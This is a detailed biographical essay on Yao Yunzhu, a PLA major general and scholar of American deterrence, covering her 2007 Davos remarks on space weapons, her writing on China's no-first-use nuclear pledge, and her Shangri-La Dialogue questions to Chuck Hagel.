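# The career of Yao Yunzhu, Chinese general and scholar of US defense policy

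## From soldier to military researcher, 1970–2007

Yao Yunzhu is a retired major general of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and a scholar of US defense policy, nuclear deterrence and Chinese-American military relations. She joined the PLA in 1970, took a degree in English, and worked as a researcher at the Academy of Military Science (AMS) in Beijing, where she later directed the Center on China-America Defense Relations. After retiring, she joined the academic committee of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Foreign officials and analysts know her mainly from conferences. She speaks fluent English and was one of the few Chinese officers they could expect to meet abroad and question about Chinese military policy.

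The PLA answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which the party's leader normally chairs. The AMS is the PLA's main research institute for strategy and doctrine (the settled principles on which an army expects to fight). An officer who works there writes papers and attends seminars as an academic would, but she remains under military discipline, and outsiders have always found it hard to tell her own opinions from the institution's.

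Yao's rank has caused some confusion abroad. In 2007 she was a senior colonel, a rank between colonel and major general with no exact American counterpart. The Washington Times (2007) equated it with brigadier general, the one-star rank in the US forces. *In Our Lifetime*, a short item on the same events in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave her rank as "Col. (or Brig. Gen., depending on the report)". A Chinese major general also wears one star, as the analyst Elsa Kania noted in *Holding Up Half the Sky?* (2016), so a foreign reader could easily take Yao for a general before she became one.

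Much of the contact between Chinese officers and foreign specialists takes place in unofficial talks, also called Track II, among scholars, retired officers and former officials. Because the participants do not negotiate for their governments, they can try out ideas that an official delegation could not raise. The AMS hosted one such meeting in March 1995, when its president received a delegation from the Atlantic Council, an American policy institute. Over four days the visitors met more than fifty Chinese strategic experts and had the chance to obtain 100 military books and journals, according to the preface of *Chinese Views of Future Warfare*, edited by Michael Pillsbury. They also met the serving defense minister, General Chi Haotian, so the Chinese side was evidently much more official than the American side.

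### Soldier, translator, doctoral student

Press reports give Yao's age as 52 in late January 2007 and 60 in June 2014, which puts her birth in the first half of 1954. She was fifteen or sixteen when she enlisted. The PLA had resumed recruiting women only in 1967, at a rate of about 7,500 a year. According to Kania, it has never conscripted women, so Yao was a volunteer. For decades afterwards, women made up about 5 percent of the force or less, and most of them worked in administration, medicine, communications or propaganda. Kania counted only about fifty who had become generals or admirals by 2016.

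The fullest outline of what Yao did next is a profile from CISS at Tsinghua University, *YAO Yunzhu*, which lists her posts as squad leader, staff officer, translator, instructor and researcher, then deputy director and director of research divisions, and finally director of a research center. A 2016 profile from Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS), also titled *YAO Yunzhu*, confirms that she began as an enlisted soldier. Neither profile gives dates or units for the early posts, and it is unclear whether she worked as a translator before or after she studied English formally. Ranks do not help fill this gap, because Yao had none for her first eighteen years in the army. The PLA had abolished them in 1965 and did not restore them until 1988.

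In 1988, at about thirty-four, she took a master's degree in English language and literature at the PLA Institute of Foreign Languages in Luoyang, central China. The degree let her read American writing on defense directly, at a time when Chinese officers without English had to wait for translations. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN) profile *Yunzhu YAO* lists translated books among her publications, along with her own books and papers on US military affairs, nuclear policy and Asian security.

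She spent 1995–96 as a visiting scholar at the University of London's School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) and received a doctorate in military science from the AMS in 1998. In 1999 she went to the United States as an Eisenhower Fellow. The CISS profile calls her an "Eisenhower Foundation exchange scholar", but most others call her an Eisenhower Fellow, and Eisenhower Fellowships' *CHINA SYMPOSIUM* lists her among the organization's fellows as "China 1999".

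An Eisenhower Fellowship is closer to a study tour than a research post. Wikipedia's *Eisenhower Fellowships* describes an individual program of five to seven weeks in which fellows meet experts and senior officials in government, industry, universities and the arts. The organization had run its first program for China only in 1997, so Yao was among the early Chinese participants. Nearly twenty years later she spoke at its symposium in Beijing about what the fellowship had meant to her personally and professionally. The program had a clear attraction for a student of American defense policy, who could question Americans in person instead of working from their documents.

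### The book on deterrence

Judging by how often her biographers cite it, *Post-war American Deterrence: Theories and Policies* is Yao's best-known book from these years. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. American strategists developed most of its vocabulary after 1945, with nuclear weapons in mind. The title suggests that the book covers both their ideas and the policies that American governments drew from them.

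The biographies establish little about the book beyond its title. The IISS profile *YAO Yunzhu* (2025) and the APLN profile give the title only in English, with no year, publisher or Chinese original, and do not summarize the argument. The Asan Institute's *Asan Plenum*, a speaker's biography from a South Korean policy institute, mentions both the book and her 1998 doctorate. None of these biographies connects the two, though the book may have grown out of the doctorate, since its subject would suit a dissertation in military science. Yao also wrote chapters for two collections, one on security strategy in the Asia-Pacific and one of Chinese scholars' views on the strategic legacy of the twentieth century. The list of her publications shows that she had made American deterrence theory a specialty, and she would draw on it in the papers on Chinese nuclear policy that she published from 2006.

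### Two political seats

Yao also held two positions that were less important than they sound in English. According to the IISS profile *YAO Yunzhu* (2018), she was elected to the 10th National People's Congress, China's legislature, in 2002 and to the 17th Congress of the Communist Party in 2007. CISS lists her as serving in the legislature from 2003 to 2007 and holding her party congress seat from 2007 to 2012.

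The National People's Congress has close to 3,000 members and meets in full once a year. Kania describes it as a consultative body that observers typically regard as a powerless "rubber stamp" for the party. The military has its own deputies, whose official task is to speak for the troops. A commentary in PLA Daily (2022), the military's newspaper, urged them to speak bluntly, arguing that family members need not talk in circles. Military deputies need not be senior. According to China Daily's *Female deputies set sights on their new role in NPC* (2013), those who met reporters that year included China's first woman astronaut and a 28-year-old sniper from the marines. A Party Congress meets every five years, mainly to approve the party's program and choose its Central Committee. Yao attended as a delegate, but this did not make her a member of the committee.

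The two seats indicate Yao's standing in the PLA, but they are not evidence that she helped make defense policy. The PLA does not send people it distrusts to such gatherings, and it had chosen her twice within five years. This affects how to interpret what she said in Switzerland in January 2007.

### Davos, January 2007

On January 11, 2007 (early on January 12 in China), China struck one of its own defunct weather satellites, more than 500 miles up, with a kinetic kill vehicle, which destroys its target by colliding with it. A ballistic missile carried the vehicle into space. Erik Quam, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, noted that nobody had tested an anti-satellite weapon in space for more than two decades. The test alarmed the United States and Japan, partly because of the debris and partly because American forces depend heavily on satellites.

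Beijing handled the aftermath badly. The American analyst James Mulvenon described the sequence in *Rogue Warriors?*, an article for the *China Leadership Monitor*. The White House made the test public on January 18. On January 19 a Foreign Ministry spokesman would neither confirm nor deny it, and the Defense Ministry's foreign affairs office told a news agency that it knew of no test. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until January 23, when it added that the test threatened no country and that China still opposed weapons in space.

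Two days later, Yao, then head of the Asia-Pacific office at the AMS, attended a dinner at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Jerusalem Post reported that the dinner's topic was North Korea, one of her fields, and she brought up the satellite herself. She said China wanted to keep space peaceful and wanted all countries to agree on that. "But personally, I'm pessimistic about it," she added. "My prediction: Outer space is going to be weaponized in our lifetime."

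She reminded the guests that China and Russia had presented a draft outline for a treaty against weapons in space at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in June 2002. The United States had objected that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was sufficient. Russia replied that the 1967 treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction and allows other weapons in orbit. Yao then said, without naming any country but China, that if there was to be a space superpower, "it will have company," and that China would not be the only one. The Washington Times took this as a reference to the United States. She gave no details about the test.

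What Yao said about treaties was standard policy. China's disarmament ambassador, Cheng Jingye, had told the same Geneva conference in June 2006 that weapons in orbit would endanger every country's satellites and that prevention was the better course, as China Daily (2006) reported. Her prediction was consistent with that policy, since one can want a ban and expect not to get it, but Chinese diplomats were not saying in public that they expected to fail. The prediction also made the test look better, because if weapons were going into space whatever China did, then China was keeping up with a race and had not started one.

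Yao seems to have been the first Chinese officer to discuss the test openly as something that had happened. The Washington Times called her remarks the first on the test by any member of the Chinese military, which is slightly too strong, since Mulvenon cites a January 19 interview with Major General Peng Guangqian, also of the AMS. Peng accused the United States of "slight neurosis" and called the destruction of a satellite "just ordinary technology" for a country that could bring astronauts home. He spoke before Beijing had admitted anything, however, and maintained that China had carried out no military activities in space.

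AsiaNews presented Yao's forecast about several countries as a declaration of Chinese ambition, under the headline *China wants to become a military space superpower*. The quotations are nearly identical across outlets, and Mulvenon took his from an Associated Press story by Edith Lederer, so the public record of the evening probably comes from one reporter's notes.

The Washington Times described Yao as one of a "small group of fluent English speakers" whom the usually secretive PLA uses to deal with foreigners. Mulvenon called her a "polished English-speaker" and a well-known "barbarian handler", a sardonic phrase among China specialists for officials whose job is to manage foreigners, and wrote that she often represented the PLA officially at security conferences abroad. He thought this gave her remarks more weight, because an officer with a long record of delivering official messages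 had spoken at a very prominent forum, on an extremely sensitive subject, just after the government's admission. He thought she might be reflecting a new attitude in the PLA, and he also cited a change in China's defense white papers. Those of 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2004 had all called for keeping weapons out of space, but the one published in December 2006, a few weeks before the test, dropped the passage.

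Other military writers had been moving toward the same view. In August 2006 researchers at the PLA's National Defense University argued in the *People's Daily* that the armed forces must be ready to protect the country's interests in space, according to China Daily's *'Military should address space security'* (2006). Quam found a series of Chinese articles from that year that assumed the United States and Russia were already racing to deploy anti-satellite weapons. He also warned that it is often hard to know how far such authors speak for the leadership, although official media must vet them to some extent. By the time Yao spoke in Davos, her pessimism was common enough among Chinese military writers that she needed no special instruction to voice it.

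Mulvenon's own article gives the best reason to doubt that Yao was delivering a prepared message. His main finding was that the Chinese government had failed to coordinate any response, possibly because civilian leaders had not known the date of the test. The military press published nothing that looked authoritative until February 2, when an article by a deputy chief of the general staff defended China's military modernization without mentioning the satellite. A government that disorganized is unlikely to have drafted a line for a dinner about North Korea. More probably, Yao knew from long practice how far she could go, and the word "personally" protected her superiors as much as it described her opinion.

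Nothing suggests that they thought she had gone too far, and she took her seat at the Party Congress that October. In November 2009 Xu Qiliang, the commander of the Chinese air force, went further than she had. He said in an interview carried by DefenceTalk that China must build its own "outer space force" because "only power can protect peace".

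## Her work on nuclear deterrence and China's no-first-use pledge, 2006–2013

Yao also worked on space, but her main subject between 2006 and 2013 was nuclear weapons. During those years she explained China's nuclear policy to American readers and audiences in a book chapter, a lecture and two commentaries. She repeatedly discussed the purpose of China's nuclear weapons and whether anything could lead China to give them a larger role.

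Her answers depend on a few terms. Deterrence by denial relies on a state's ability to defeat an attack, and deterrence by retaliation on its threat to punish one. Minimum deterrence is a small-scale form of deterrence by retaliation. Under a definition published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2012), which advises the US Congress, a state practicing it threatens the least damage that will prevent an attack and keeps as few weapons as it can. After its first nuclear test in 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, a pledge known as no first use (NFU). A state that intends to keep such a promise must be able to absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Yao judged nearly every weapons program she discussed by its effect on China's second-strike capability.

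### The 2006 chapter

In August 2005, American and Chinese specialists met in Honolulu for unofficial talks on nuclear weapons. The Pacific Forum, a policy institute there, published the papers the following January in *U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2006), by Cossa, Lavoy and colleagues. Yao's chapter was "Chinese Nuclear Policy and the Future of Minimum Deterrence". A Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, had recently implied that China might use nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants disowned his remark several times, and Yao dismissed it in a footnote as one officer's personal view.

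Yao explained that Chinese authors seldom write of nuclear "strategy" or "doctrine". They prefer "policy", which covers both the thinking behind the weapons and the principles for building, managing and using them. She took this preference as a sign that Chinese leaders value nuclear weapons mainly as political instruments. The policy had five parts: no first use, a promise never to threaten states without nuclear weapons, a small retaliatory force, opposition to placing nuclear weapons on foreign soil, and support for abolishing them.

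Yao then described the same policy in American terms, drawing on the theory she had studied for her book on deterrence.

| China's deterrence is | and not | Yao's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| strategic | operational or tactical | Nuclear weapons prevent nuclear war; they do not help to win battles |
| retaliatory | based on denial | The force threatens what an enemy values, such as cities, and not the enemy's weapons |
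| central | extended | It protects China alone and offers no "nuclear umbrella" to allies |
| general | immediate | It applies to every nuclear power and names no particular enemy |
| defensive | offensive | China strikes only after an enemy has struck |
| minimum | limited or maximum | A small force is enough if it is certain to retaliate |

Yao was uneasy about the word "minimum" because to her it suggested a number. She judged the force by whether enough of it would survive an attack to make retaliation certain. Several Western scholars believed that China was moving toward "limited deterrence", in which it would also use nuclear threats to discourage conventional attack and to control how a war escalated. Yao disagreed, arguing that the policy was the same as long as China meant its nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons.

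Chinese scholars also disagreed about the label. Wu (2013) listed Yao's account alongside several others, including "assured retaliation", the term used by the American scholars Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros, and Li Bin's view that China aims to resist coercion rather than to deter. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) placed Yao in a "minimum nuclear deterrence" school and explained that some Chinese experts had adopted American terms after years of failing to make themselves understood. Much of this disagreement is over terminology, since all these writers describe a force meant for retaliation.

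Yao expected pressure on the policy from new nuclear neighbors, Taiwan and American missile defense. The neighbors worried her least. India and Pakistan had joined the nuclear powers, but China's deterrence had never focused on one enemy and could extend to another. She also reported that China was confident of keeping the Korean Peninsula free of nuclear weapons through negotiation, but North Korea tested its first bomb nine months after the volume appeared.

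Taiwan was more serious, because it was the only place where she could imagine two nuclear powers fighting each other directly. Even there, she thought China could not keep American conventional forces out by threatening a nuclear attack. The United States had far more nuclear weapons and could outmatch China at every step of an escalation, so nobody would believe the threat. This practical argument for NFU depends on China's weakness, so a stronger China would have less reason to accept it.

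Missile defense was "by far the most significant factor". In 2002, the United States had left the treaty limiting such defenses. Yao compared China's force to a single dagger that a dying man throws at his attacker, who could strike without fear if he had a shield against it. In a hypothetical case, China has 200 warheads and one in ten survives an American first strike, leaving 20 to launch. If defenses stop half of those, only 10 arrive. China would need 400 warheads to get 20 through again, although its aim has not changed.

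Yao concluded that missile defense might change the size of China's arsenal but not the nature of its policy. "Slight increases or decreases" would only reflect new calculations of how many weapons were enough, and she would not guess whether that was a two-digit or three-digit number. The policy could also change greatly while the arsenal stayed the same size, if planners began designing weapons to win wars. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes her forecast hard to check, since foreigners can count missile silos in satellite images but cannot observe a government's reasoning. The forecast is still partly testable, because she expected any changes to be slight and said that excess weapons would waste China's limited budget.

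### Omaha and Harvard, 2009–10

In July 2009 Yao presented this account in Omaha, Nebraska, at the first deterrence symposium held by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces and for planning their use. In *2009 Deterrence Symposium Opening Remarks*, its commander, General Chilton, welcomed her along with speakers from Russia, Britain, France, Pakistan and India. He admitted that the United States had neglected deterrence since the Cold War and had let a generation "skip class".

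The Chinese edition of *Air and Space Power Journal* published her talk that December, and a forum member posted the full text under the title *China's Perspective on Nuclear Deterrence*. Yao said that for much of the Cold War, China had rejected the word "deterrence" because American use had given it overtones of blackmail and coercion. She thought this understandable in a country that had itself faced nuclear threats, citing American ones from the Korean War and the 1958 Taiwan crisis and Soviet talk of a preemptive strike in 1969. Chinese military theorists accepted the word only after a debate in the late 1980s and early 1990s. She argued that they had followed its logic all along, since a small force that can retaliate makes sense only as a deterrent.

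Dean Cheng, an American analyst of the PLA, pointed out that the Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, covers both deterring an enemy from acting and compelling it to act. The PLA's encyclopedia defines a strategy of *weishe* as showing or threatening force to make an opponent submit. When Yao called China's posture "pure deterrence", she was using the narrower American meaning. That may well describe the nuclear force, given China's no-first-use pledge, but an American officer could not safely assume the same restraint in every Chinese text that used the word.

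Yao contrasted the United States and China more sharply than she had in 2006. American theorists had worked out detailed ways to fight a limited nuclear war and control its escalation, whereas Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping had never believed that anyone could control or win one. She cited reports that an American war plan for Taiwan had an annex on nuclear weapons. She warned that, for China, any nuclear attack would justify nuclear retaliation, however small the warhead or the damage. She also criticized the American nuclear umbrella over Asian allies. Washington defended it as a way to keep those allies from building their own bombs. Yao thought that its main purpose was to hold alliances together and that it gave America's enemies a reason to want nuclear weapons.

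The talk's new idea was that China relied on uncertainty more than any other nuclear power did. A state can deter an attack by making the consequences obvious, or by leaving an enemy too unsure of them to try. Yao argued that secrecy was a sensible choice for a country with a small force and no wish to spend more.

Secrecy also had drawbacks. Cossa and colleagues reported that the Americans at Honolulu had warned that the United States would be less willing to cut its own arsenal without a clearer view of China's. Secrecy also encouraged high guesses. In 2010 the American analyst Richard Fisher, in an article reposted in the tres thread, offered a worst case of more than 500 Chinese warheads by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. Such fears helped make the case for the missile defenses that Yao wanted the United States to limit.

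That November, at semi-official talks in Beijing, she made a more practical suggestion. According to the US embassy's leaked report of the meeting, in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009), she proposed "joint assurances" that neither country would use conventional weapons against the other's nuclear forces. She told the Americans that Chinese academics could then "stop discussing whether to abandon NFU" (the no-first-use pledge).

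Yao was a fellow at Harvard's Weatherhead Center for International Affairs in 2009–10 when the Obama administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy. She welcomed much of it in *A Chinese Perspective on the Nuclear Posture Review* (2010). The administration had promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they attacked with chemical weapons. It had also given up developing nuclear weapons for new missions and set a goal that nuclear weapons would one day serve only to deter nuclear attack.

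However, she called the review's position on the role of nuclear weapons "one step forward and a half step backward". Washington had attached conditions to its promise and was keeping its forces on high alert. It also planned to rely more on missile defense and conventional long-range missiles, the two biggest threats to a small Chinese force. The review did not mention Taiwan, and Yao wanted to know whether Washington counted the island as a partner it might defend with nuclear weapons.

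She had also counted 37 references to China, compared with two in the leaked portions of the previous review. Eighteen paired China with Russia in passages on "strategic stability", which she took to mean that Washington now accepted mutual deterrence with China as a fact. This was too optimistic. American participants had told the Chinese side in Beijing the previous November that mutual deterrence existed but that no US leader would say so in public. Yao was still pressing the point in November 2011, in a statement printed in *Progress Despite Disagreements* (2011), by Cossa, Glosserman and Pottinger. By then she claimed only "at least a tacit understanding" that stability depended on each side being vulnerable to the other.

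Cossa and colleagues noticed an inconsistency in the Chinese argument at that meeting. Chinese speakers asked Americans to trust the no-first-use pledge, which is a statement of intent. But when Americans said their missile defenses were not aimed at China, the same speakers objected that intentions change and only capabilities count. Yao's 2010 commentary has the same weakness, because she wanted Washington to limit its capabilities while China offered a promise.

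### The dispute of 2013

On April 16, 2013, the Chinese government issued a defense white paper, an official policy statement published about every two years. It omitted the no-first-use pledge, which every earlier edition since 1998 had contained.

In *Is China Changing Its Position on Nuclear Weapons?* (New York Times, 2013), James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, drew attention to the gap and argued that officials could hardly have forgotten a sentence they had repeated for half a century. He added that Xi Jinping had also left out the pledge in a speech to the PLA's missile force the previous December, and had described nuclear weapons as support for China's status as a major power. Acton suggested that China might want to keep the option of using nuclear weapons first if it feared that the United States could destroy most of its nuclear forces with conventional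 weapons and intercept the rest with missile defenses.

Yao, by then a major general and director of the AMS's Center on China-America Defense Relations, answered on April 22 in *China Will Not Change Its Nuclear Policy* (2013). Earlier white papers had surveyed all of national defense, she wrote, but this one covered only the employment of the armed forces and had no section on defense policy, where the pledge usually appeared. The white paper tasked the missile force with deterring nuclear attack and carrying out nuclear counterattacks, both of which were consistent with no first use. China's previous president, Hu Jintao, had reaffirmed the pledge in Seoul a year before.

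She then conceded that speculation about the pledge had "not been conjured up without reason". Chinese commentators were calling for a change, and she acknowledged two developments that supported their case. American missile defenses might intercept any Chinese missiles that survived a first strike, and new American conventional weapons might be able to destroy Chinese nuclear forces on the ground. She pointed to a recent US law that ordered a report on whether American "conventional and nuclear forces" could neutralize the tunnels in which China was said to hide its missiles.

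A day later, the Pacific Forum published a revised text, *China Will Not Change its Nuclear Policy* (2013). In the first version, Yao wrote that the new conventional weapons could make the no-first-use pledge "redundant" once the United States had deployed them. In the revision, she wrote that they would "discredit" it only if Washington adopted such strikes as official doctrine. This set a stricter condition for abandoning the pledge, based on declared US policy rather than US capability.

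Acton replied to the first version in *Debating China's No-First-Use Commitment* (2013). He agreed that a nuclear counterattack mission is compatible with no first use, but argued that the pledge also requires a state to renounce other missions, and the 2013 white paper renounced none. His best point, about the format, was that the 2008 white paper had included the pledge in a very similar description of the missile force's role, so a thematic paper on operations was an obvious place for it in 2013. Yao's explanation does not account for the 2008 passage.

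Acton's other new evidence was weaker. A Chinese diplomat had just told a conference in Geneva that China "has adhered" to NFU, and Acton wondered whether the tense left China's current position unclear. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists checked the Chinese original and reported in *China Still Committed to No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) that it describes a pledge that China has kept scrupulously from the start and will keep to the end. Another Chinese diplomat had repeated the pledge at the United Nations eight days before the white paper came out.

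In *China Has Not (Yet) Changed Its Position on Nuclear Weapons*, Fravel agreed with Yao. He accepted the explanation about format and added that a government that dropped NFU to frighten its enemies would want them to know, so it would not do it by leaving a sentence out of a report. He wrote that Chinese strategists had debated the pledge in the mid to late 2000s, and that some had suggested a conventional attack on nuclear forces, or on the Three Gorges Dam, might count as a first use against China. Senior leaders had then decided to keep the policy. Fravel still saw "perhaps growing ambiguity" about how it would apply in extreme conditions, which is close to what Yao had conceded.

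Acton had found a flaw in Yao's explanation of the text, but she had better evidence about the policy, because Chinese officials were repeating the pledge elsewhere in the same weeks.

Yao ended with three proposals: talks on nuclear policy to reassure both sides, an NFU agreement among all the nuclear-weapon states, and a binding treaty to limit or ban the use of nuclear weapons. The first was the most practical, but China was part of the obstacle. Acton noted that it had declined repeated invitations from two American presidents. Kulacki thought the second would make the first fail, because talks centered on getting the United States to adopt NFU had always failed. Unlike her 2009 suggestion, which she did not repeat, none of the three dealt directly with conventional strikes on nuclear forces.

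### The pledge and the arsenal since 2013

Yao was right in her disagreement with Acton, as China has kept the pledge in its official statements. It restated the pledge without conditions in its 2019 defense white paper and promised to keep its nuclear forces at the minimum level national security required. In 2024 it formally proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, much as Yao had suggested. It repeated the pledge in a November 2025 white paper on arms control.

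Her forecast of a "slight" increase in warhead numbers has been much less accurate. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s by 2024. In its December 2025 report, it noted that production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Whether the arsenal is still "minimum" depends on the definition. If the word means as few weapons as possible, a force that triples in four years qualifies only if deterrence has become about three times harder. Yao's relative definition allows for that possibility, and her old concerns remain common in China. CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023) describes recent Chinese authors' worries that missile defenses, precision weapons and attacks in space and cyberspace could all undermine a second strike. But American defenses had grown far more slowly than the Chinese arsenal.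 The United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California throughout those four years, although in 2020 a US ship also shot down a test missile of intercontinental range, a possibility Chinese experts had raised in 2011. Fear of what the United States might build next could explain a larger Chinese force, but it sets no obvious limit on the size of that force.

Foreign experts disagree about the cause, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024). Some see a reaction to American weapons, while others see a more ambitious China. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, finds it "almost certain" that Beijing now has purposes beyond defensive deterrence, and links them to Taiwan. Warhead numbers alone cannot prove this, for the reason Yao gave in 2006. The way China operates its forces is better evidence. According to the Pentagon,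 China is preparing to launch missiles on warning of an incoming attack, before the first enemy warhead lands. That can be consistent with NFU, since the enemy would have fired first, but it is very different from the force Yao described, which would absorb an attack before retaliating. Launching on warning also gives leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

The larger arsenal also weakens her argument about Taiwan. In 2006 she told Americans that China would not threaten nuclear war to keep them out of a conflict there, because it was too weak for anyone to believe the threat. With 1,000 warheads, China could make such a threat more believable, and Americans would have to rely much more on China's no-first-use pledge.

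## Directing the Center on China-America Defense Relations

The Center on China-America Defense Relations is a research office inside the AMS. Yao was directing it by April 2013, when she answered Acton. No published biography gives the date of her appointment or of her promotion to major general. She held a different post at the academy in January 2007, so she took over the Center between then and April 2013. She was still a senior colonel in 2009 and had become a major general by April 2013.

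It is also unclear when she gave up the post. In June 2016, *Military scholar*, by Zhang Yunbi of China Daily, called her only a "senior fellow", while Peking University's profile still listed her as director in September. The Asan Institute's biography gives her both titles at once, so the newspaper's wording does not prove that she had stepped down.

Neither Yao's biographies nor those of her colleagues mention when the AMS set up the Center or how large it was, but they do identify some of the staff. Her deputy in 2013 was Senior Colonel Zhao Xiaozhuo. In *解析奥巴马政府的军事战略* (an analysis of the Obama administration's military strategy), published in a Peking University yearbook, Zhao (2013) started from the American Joint Chiefs' definition of strategy and argued that Washington's turn toward Asia was having an enormous effect on China's security. Lyu Jinghua, a colonel who worked on cybersecurity,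 was a research fellow at the Center until leaving the PLA in 2016, and joined the HD Centre, a mediation organization, in 2021. Another research fellow, Zhao Weibin, wrote regularly in English about American defense budgets, Pentagon reports and space policy (China-US Focus, *Commentaries by Zhao Weibin*).

Judging by these publications, the Center's researchers read American documents closely and explained Chinese positions to foreigners. A separate military office for international cooperation handles the official talks with the Pentagon, so Yao could argue with American officials in public without having to reach an agreement with them.

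### An on-and-off relationship

The military contacts the Center studied had a long history of breaking down. The Congressional Research Service's 2015 report *U.S.-China Military Contacts* traces them to the Cold War, when both countries feared the Soviet Union and the United States sold China helicopters, torpedoes and artillery-locating radars. Washington suspended contacts and arms sales in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed demonstrators in Beijing. President Clinton resumed contacts in 1993, but they were never as close again.

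On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. The American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where the PLA held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then allowed military contacts only case by case. Beijing initiated most of the later breaks in contact. The PLA suspended exchanges in October 2008 and January 2010, both times after an American president notified Congress of arms sales to Taiwan.

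Yao offered an explanation in December 2014, at the annual conference of the Chinese newspaper Global Times. She compared military ties to a relief valve, as Bi (2014) reported in *姚云竹:中美两军关系达到史上最好*. When the two countries quarreled over politics or trade, they let off pressure by cooling or stopping military contacts. This is plausible, since a government can show anger by canceling an admiral's visit with far less harm to itself than cutting trade would cause.

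She was less fair about who was responsible. She blamed an American policy, dating from the 1990s, of blocking, excluding and restricting the PLA. This was partly true, because Congress had restricted contacts in its defense act for fiscal year 2000. But she did not mention that the PLA had ordered the two most recent suspensions. The Congressional Research Service described these as attempts to gain leverage, in which the PLA blamed "obstacles" that only the United States could remove: arms sales to Taiwan, reconnaissance near China and the law restricting contacts. Zhao Weibin listed the same three obstacles in 2017.

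Americans disagreed about whether the contacts were worthwhile. Supporters hoped they would prevent accidents, while skeptics feared that joint exercises would teach the PLA to fight better. In October 2016, Zhao Weibin unintentionally strengthened the skeptics' case by recommending that the PLA join American-led exercises to become familiar with American weapons and tactics.

### Questions for Chuck Hagel

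Yao's best-known appearances as director were at the Shangri-La Dialogue, the annual meeting of defense ministers, officers and analysts in Singapore. The American defense secretary traditionally gives an early speech there and takes questions from the audience. In his speech on June 1, 2013, Chuck Hagel explained the "rebalance", the Obama administration's plan to shift attention and forces toward Asia, and accused China's government and military of links to cyber intrusions.

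Yao stood up in uniform and told him that many people saw the rebalance "as an attempt to contain China's rising influence". The United States denied this, she said, but "China is not convinced". According to The Strategist's *Asian gazing (part II)* (2013), she also saw a tension between Washington's promise to engage with China and its assurances to Asian allies. She spoke for her country this time, whereas at Davos in 2007 she had said that she was speaking personally.

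Hagel replied that the United States welcomed "a strong and emerging and responsible China", as it welcomed the rise of India and Indonesia. He said America's interest in the region was not new, since it had been a Pacific power for 200 years. He added that the two countries could avoid miscalculation by talking directly, as their militaries were increasingly doing. *Hagel Addresses Chinese Concerns During Shangri-La Dialogue* (Parrish, 2013) also quoted an unnamed American defense official who said that China was the only country asking about containment. The remark proves little, because China was the only supposed target of containment.

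Hagel had not really addressed Yao's point about allies. Japan wanted American help partly because it was worried about China, and more American ships and aircraft could hardly reassure Japan without worrying China. Better communication might prevent an accident, but it would not remove that conflict of interests.

She returned to the subject that afternoon on a panel about missile defense with General Michael Keltz, the head of strategic planning at US Pacific Command. Yao called American defenses in the region "detrimental to strategic trust". Keltz replied that they were there because of North Korea and were not designed to counter China's nuclear forces. Marcus noted in *How talking at Asia security meet lessens US China tensions* that the two generals evidently knew each other. Keltz was pleased to be having the argument in public. He said that not so long ago, military relations had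 meant deciding whether to send another table-tennis team or a military band to Beijing.

The exchange the following year was sharper. In November 2013, China had declared an air defense identification zone over the East China Sea. In such a zone, which usually extends well beyond a country's own airspace, the country asks aircraft to identify themselves. China's zone covered the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyu. On May 31, 2014, Hagel told the Singapore meeting that China's conduct in the South China Sea was "destabilising and unilateral".

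Yao had planned to ask about military cooperation but dropped the question after hearing Hagel's speech. *Rapid-fire questions turn up heat on Hagel* (Zhao Shengnan, 2014) reports that she instead asked four questions in quick succession, even though the moderator tried twice to stop her. She asked which law China had broken by declaring the zone, and which law the United States had consulted before setting up its own.

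Hagel answered that China had announced its zone without consulting anyone. He repeated that countries should settle territorial disputes peacefully and that Japan administered the islands. *Hagel at Shangri-La*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian policy institute, judged that he had handled the question "with ease". Yao complained afterwards that Hagel had not answered directly or sufficiently and that she had no chance to challenge his "wrong answers".

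She was right that he had not named a law, but he could have given a better answer. When China announced the zone, Secretary of State John Kerry had pointed out that the United States does not apply its identification rules to foreign aircraft that do not intend to enter American airspace. China's rules applied even to aircraft that did not intend to enter Chinese airspace, although this difference did not make China's zone illegal.

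Yao's larger complaint, which she made to reporters, was that the American alliance system dominated Asian security and that Washington had never made China's place in it clear. She wanted a security framework that included China more fully. China did not wish to challenge American leadership, she said, but "still needs to have its voice heard". She did not explain how such a framework would work or how it would handle island disputes between China and American allies.

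Her account of the South China Sea was weaker. She said the sea had not been a problem until recently, when other countries hurried to draw baselines (the lines from which a state measures its maritime zones) and enlarge atolls to support their claims. But China and Vietnam had fought over islands there in 1974 and 1988, and China was starting to enlarge reefs itself, on a much greater scale than its neighbors.

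### The South China Sea panel, 2016

In June 2016 Yao, previously an audience member at the Shangri-La Dialogue, was a speaker at its first special session on the South China Sea. She took most of the questions, more than a dozen. She advised governments to treat the dispute quietly and "downplay its importance". She argued that constant publicity made it harder to settle, and that there would be more room for cooperation if everyone set it aside for a while.

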